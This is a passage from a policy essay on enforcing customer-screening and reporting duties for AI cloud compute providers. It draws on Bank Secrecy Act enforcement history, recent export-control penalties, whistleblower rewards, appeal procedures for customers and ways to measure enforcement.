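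For AI computing, the equivalent figures are chip sales and power use. Suppose a chipmaker's records show that a provider bought 20,000 H100s, and the provider says that 12,000 are running and 8,000 are in storage. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip, so 12,000 chips should need about 16 megawatts before cooling. If the computers are drawing 25 megawatts, nearly all 20,000 chips are probably running, and someone is using 8,000 chips, twice the Singapore company's order, that don't appear in the provider's accounts.

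A mismatch can have an innocent cause. In 1979, three Miami banks each sent the Federal Reserve between $24.6 million and $39 million in cash that wasn't accounted for in reports, and regulators said some such gaps came from deposits by other banks, which the law exempted from reporting. The test also doesn't detect bad judgment, since a provider could account for all 4,000 of the Singapore company's chips without asking who owns the company. BIS's export records don't cover chips sold to a data center in Virginia, so the unit would need a legal right to see domestic sales.

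Test applications let inspectors check a provider's judgment directly. An inspector could pose as the founder of a new company, ask for 4,000 chips and decline to name the main investor. The provider passes if it asks the right questions and reports the company when the answers are poor. The test would also reveal a salesperson who coached the applicant on how to avoid a match. The method is practical, since GAO investigators used a fictitious company in 2009 to buy night-vision equipment and other sensitive items from American sellers. A $43 million order is harder to fake because few fictitious companies can show that much money, so a real company might have to lend its name.

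The Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal relied more on paperwork. It would have let the department assess a provider every year, or whenever the department judged the risk high enough, and request an audit of the provider's identification program. The proposal did not specify who would carry out the audit. An auditor whom the provider chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so the unit should choose the auditor and bill the provider. The auditor's most useful test would be to run last year's customers through the screening software again, with a few listed names added, and check whether the right alerts appear.

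Finally, the unit can compare match rates between similar providers if they have enough large customers. At a typical rate of 2 percent, a provider with 300 such customers has only about a 1 in 400 chance of finding no matches. Comparison won't expose a negligent provider if the whole industry is neglecting its duty, as many banks may have been in 1978.

GAO wanted regulators to run in-depth tests on perhaps 10 percent of the banks they examined each year. It wanted them to choose these banks at random until Treasury had good enough data to identify suspicious ones. The bank regulators preferred to concentrate on particular regions. A compute unit could inspect all of the largest cloud companies every year and choose small ones at random.

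### The Bank of Boston and the flood of reports

Egan and Heim, drawing on Linn's legal history *Redefining the Bank Secrecy Act* (2010), write that regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985. That is only a slight exaggeration. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (1986) reports that seven institutions had paid civil penalties totaling about $800,000 by the end of 1984. Each penalty accompanied or replaced a criminal case.

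On February 7, 1985, the First National Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to a felony for failing to report $1.22 billion in cash transactions with nine foreign banks. Its $500,000 criminal fine was a record for a financial institution under the currency laws, but it came to only 0.04 percent of the unreported money.

| Month | Reports received |
| --- | --- |
| Average month in 1984 | 59,000 |
| January 1985 | 68,000 |
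| February 1985 | 63,000 |
| April 1985 | 127,000 |
| August 1985 | 184,000 |
| December 1985 | 255,000 |

Treasury and IRS officials told GAO that enforcement had caused the rise, but GAO did not test this claim. The timing and the behavior of other banks support it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bank of Boston reassures shareholders* reported that auditors elsewhere were rechecking their books and that several major banks had admitted failures within a week. Treasury opened reviews of 76 institutions in 1985, most of which had come forward themselves.

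The Boston fine does not explain the whole increase in reports. By the IRS's count, reports had already more than quadrupled between 1979 and 1984, and Congress had made violations felonies in 1984. More penalties followed during 1985, including four against New York banks in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Crocker Fined $2 Million; Kept Cash Dealings Quiet*. Treasury imposed $5.1 million in civil penalties on 11 institutions that year. The Boston fine was trivial for the largest bank in New England, but it probably mattered because other banks saw that the government would prosecute a respectable institution.

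The figures also don't show that the government caught more criminals. Seattle's Seafirst Bank reviewed its reporting after the Boston case and later paid a $697,000 penalty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Seafirst Bank Fined $697,000 in U.S. Probe*, the bank's chairman said the unreported transactions, mostly with Canadian banks, showed no sign of crime. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but trade and tourism across the border do produce a lot of cash. The IRS center that processed the reports could handle only about 60,000 a month. Its backlog grew from 196,000 in January 1985 to 1.3 million in March 1986, when investigators searching the database could find no reports that had arrived after October. The IRS cleared the backlog that May.

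Routine bank examinations produced few cases even in 1985. According to a Treasury official, only one referral from a bank regulator led to a civil review. Most cases came from criminal investigations and from banks' own admissions, which is a reason for a compute scheme to give providers an incentive to admit their own failures.

### From guidance to loss of chips

Egan and Heim want the regulator to coach providers and also to show early that it will impose "non-trivial penalties" for deliberate failures. The regulator can do both if its response depends on why a provider failed.

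| What the inspector finds | Suitable response |
| --- | --- |
| A documented judgment that turned out to be wrong | Guidance, and no fine |
| An honest fault, such as an outdated sanctions list | A corrective plan with a deadline and a follow-up inspection |
| The same fault after a warning | A fine and an outside audit |
| Staff who ignored or hid a match | A fine tied to the value of the order, and possibly prosecution |
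| Continued refusal to comply | A ban on new large customers, then loss of access to chips |

An order to pause or stop service is a separate tool because it is aimed at a customer. The unit might need it even when the provider has done everything right.

Cutting off a provider's supply of chips is the most severe penalty and the hardest to use. BIS can deny a company export privileges, which would be devastating for a data center in Malaysia. But this might not stop an American provider from buying chips for use in the United States, so a domestic scheme would need a new power to block those purchases. The government would also hesitate to cut off Amazon, since thousands of innocent customers would suffer, and Amazon would know this. A ban on accepting new customers above the threshold is a more credible threat, because it would cost the provider money immediately without affecting existing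 customers.

### Penalty limits and two recent cases

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 under the Export Control Reform Act and $377,700 under IEEPA, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more, according to Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce Adjusts Levels of Civil Monetary Penalties for 2025* (2025). These limits still apply in 2026 because a government shutdown left no October inflation figure from which to calculate new ones, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026). Under the 2024 proposal, which used IEEPA's limits, a willful violation could also have brought a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

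The two civil limits differ greatly for a large order. A provider that failed to report the Singapore company would risk a penalty of $377,700 under the flat limit, less than 1 percent of the $43 million sale, but $86 million under the other. Which limit applies to a missing report is debatable, because the rental itself might be legal. A statute should specify that the limit depends on the value of the customer's order.

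BIS's best-known cases of early 2026 show how it uses these limits, though both companies knew who their customers were. In January, the German engineering company Exyte agreed to pay $1.5 million because its Shanghai affiliate had arranged for local suppliers to deliver 884 items to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. Mondaq's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million For Unlicensed Transfers To China's SMIC* (2026) notes that Exyte knew the items were for SMIC but did not realize that deliveries within China needed a license. BIS blamed inadequate compliance controls. A cloud company could fail in the same way if it correctly identified a listed customer but had no procedure for stopping the sale.

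In February, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for sending equipment worth $126 million to SMIC through South Korea. It had argued that assembly in Korea made the machines non-American. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* reports that BIS also required two compliance audits and imposed a three-year denial of export privileges, suspended as long as the company pays and completes the audits. A suspended penalty like this would suit a large cloud company, because the threat lasts for years and customers are unaffected if the company complies.

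CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. This combination would work poorly for a new reporting duty, since many early failures would come from confusion.

### Special measures against foreign customers

The 2024 proposal would have let the Secretary of Commerce ban foreign customers' accounts or set conditions on them, even if the customers' providers had followed every rule. It called these powers "special measures".

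For a person, the Secretary would have needed reasonable grounds to find a pattern of obtaining US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of offering services that others used for it. For a jurisdiction, the Secretary would have needed reasonable grounds to find that a significant number of foreign persons there were doing either of these things.

The procedure had several steps:

1. The Secretary weighs the evidence. For a person, this includes how far the services also have legitimate uses and whether a milder step would be enough. For a jurisdiction, it includes whether the country has a treaty on legal assistance with the United States.
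2. The Secretary consults the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence.
3. In choosing a measure, the Secretary considers the harm to US providers' competitiveness, to legitimate business and to national security.
4. The Secretary issues an unclassified written determination and notifies two committees of Congress within ten days.

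Time limits would have weakened the measure. It would have expired 365 days after the Secretary issued the determination, unless the Secretary published an extension. Providers would not have had to act for the first 180 of those days, so without an extension the measure would have bound them for only 185 days.

Special measures would also have done little about frontier AI, because training a dangerous model is not in itself malicious cyber activity. A compute scheme would need a different finding, such as reasonable grounds to believe that a customer is hiding its owner or training a model for a foreign weapons program. The consultation and written reasons are worth keeping for a long ban but not for a short hold.

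### Whistleblowers and confessions

Employees will often know about a failure long before an inspector does. The 2024 proposal gave an address where anyone could send tips but offered no reward. Egan and Heim suggest paying for tips, as Treasury does for money laundering. Under a 2022 law, people whose information leads to penalties above $1 million can receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money. The reward on an $86 million penalty would be at least $8.6 million, enough to make up for a lost career, but a $377,700 penalty would be too small to qualify for one.

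Large rewards for whistleblowers could make over-reporting worse. A compliance officer with a doubtful match might report the customer just in case, because any colleague could profit by calling a decision to clear the match a violation. The unit could reduce this risk by paying only for evidence of deliberate or reckless failures, such as an instruction to ignore alerts. Employees who report failures also need protection from dismissal, whether or not they get a reward.

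Companies can also report their own violations. Exyte did, and paid about 26 percent of the $5.7 million maximum penalty. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* (2026) notes that BIS still charged it, even though independent distributors had made the deliveries. A company that expected to pay the maximum if caught would save money by confessing on these terms only if it thought its chance of being caught was above 26 percent. Many companies would probably guess lower. Voluntary disclosure therefore works best alongside inspections and whistleblowers, which raise the chance of being caught, and denial orders and prosecutions, which make the consequences worse.

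A provider that finds and files a missing report within, say, 30 days of the original deadline could pay no fine the first time. The discount should shrink after that, and disappear once an inspector has asked for the file.

### The customer's right to object

Under the 2024 proposal, a provider facing a fine would have had 30 days to object in writing, and the Secretary another 30 to decide. A foreign customer who lost access through a special measure would have had no stated way to appeal. One existing BIS regulation, based on the same emergency powers, has a similar gap. A company that receives a penalty notice can go to federal court (Code of Federal Regulations' *Penalty imposition*), but the regulation doesn't cover a customer cut off because of someone else's order.

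The strongest American precedent is *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). The president had ordered Ralls, a US company with Chinese owners, to sell four wind farm projects near a Navy site. A federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before losing its property. A customer with a signed contract and a half-trained model could make a similar argument. A foreign company with no property in the United States would have a weaker constitutional claim, so a statute should expressly give it these rights.

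Speed matters more to most customers than elaborate hearings. At $480,000 a day, a 30-day appeal over 4,000 chips would use up $14.4 million of computing time. A workable procedure might be:

- The unit tells the customer on the first day why it ordered the hold, leaving out classified details and whether the provider filed a report.
- The customer has five working days to answer, or longer if it asks.
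- An official who did not work on the case decides within five more working days.
- The hold ends automatically if the official misses that deadline.
- The customer can then go to court, where a judge can read the classified evidence in private.

Ending holds automatically will occasionally release chips to a customer who should not have them, but without an automatic end, the unit could stop a project indefinitely by doing nothing. If a hold was mistaken, the customer should at least not have to pay the provider for chips it could not use.

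### Fining the review, not the result

Fining providers for every missed customer would bring back the crying-wolf problem, so a fine should depend on how well the provider did its review. Suppose two providers both fail to report the Singapore company. The first asked who owned it, received a convincing forged shareholder register, checked it and recorded its reasons. The second never asked about the owners, so only the second has broken the rule.

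The fine should depend on the order's value, so that the provider can't treat it as a small cost of winning a large sale. If it depended on the harm the customer later caused, the provider would face a huge risk it couldn't estimate and would again have reason to file defensive reports. Harm should affect the customer's punishment much more than the provider's.

The unit could also require a provider that keeps sending reports without any assessment to retrain its reviewers.

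### Measures that an auditor could check

Treasury could not judge its own enforcement in 1986 because it didn't know how many banks regulators had examined or how many violations they had found. Two of the regulators sent it no periodic reports. A compute unit should settle how it will measure its enforcement before the first report arrives, and an inspector general should be able to recalculate the figures from the case files.

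| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of reports that lead to action | Reports followed within a year by a hold, a license decision or a referral that another agency accepts | Rises if providers stop reporting doubtful cases |
| Time to decision | Days from filing to decision, for the middle case and the slowest tenth | Falls if staff close difficult cases early |
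| Cases that no provider reported | Customers of concern whom officials find through prosecutions, tips or intelligence | Falls if officials stop looking |
| Errors in sampled files | Share of random files in which the inspector would have decided differently | Depends on how strict the inspector is |

A low score on the first measure need not mean failure. In the earlier example, only 18 of the 418 reports were about customers of real concern, so the share would be about 4 percent even if officials acted on all 18. Changes in the share over time are more informative than its level in any one period. For time to decision, the slowest cases deserve separate attention because an average can hide a file that nobody has opened for a year. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act Violations*, a later review, found that Treasury's enforcement office was still adding staff and trying to improve how it managed cases.

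The unit can also use cases found by other means to estimate roughly how much the scheme misses. If officials learn of eight customers of concern from other sources in a year, and providers had already reported six, the scheme seems to catch about 75 percent of such customers. But with only eight cases, the true figure could plausibly be from 35 to 97 percent, so the unit should combine several years of cases before drawing conclusions. The estimated share caught may also be too high, because the customers whom prosecutors and informants find are probably easier for providers to find.

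Congress could give these measures some force by setting the compute reporting scheme to expire unless renewed, perhaps after five years. In 1981, GAO recommended that the bank reporting requirements expire unless Congress renewed them in 1984, because after ten years nobody had shown that they were worth their cost. About two-thirds of the 59 investigators GAO interviewed had made little use of the reports, though Treasury objected that the reports had already proved useful. After five years, the compute unit would have a few hundred case histories, and Congress could ask an outside auditor to read them before deciding whether to renew the scheme.
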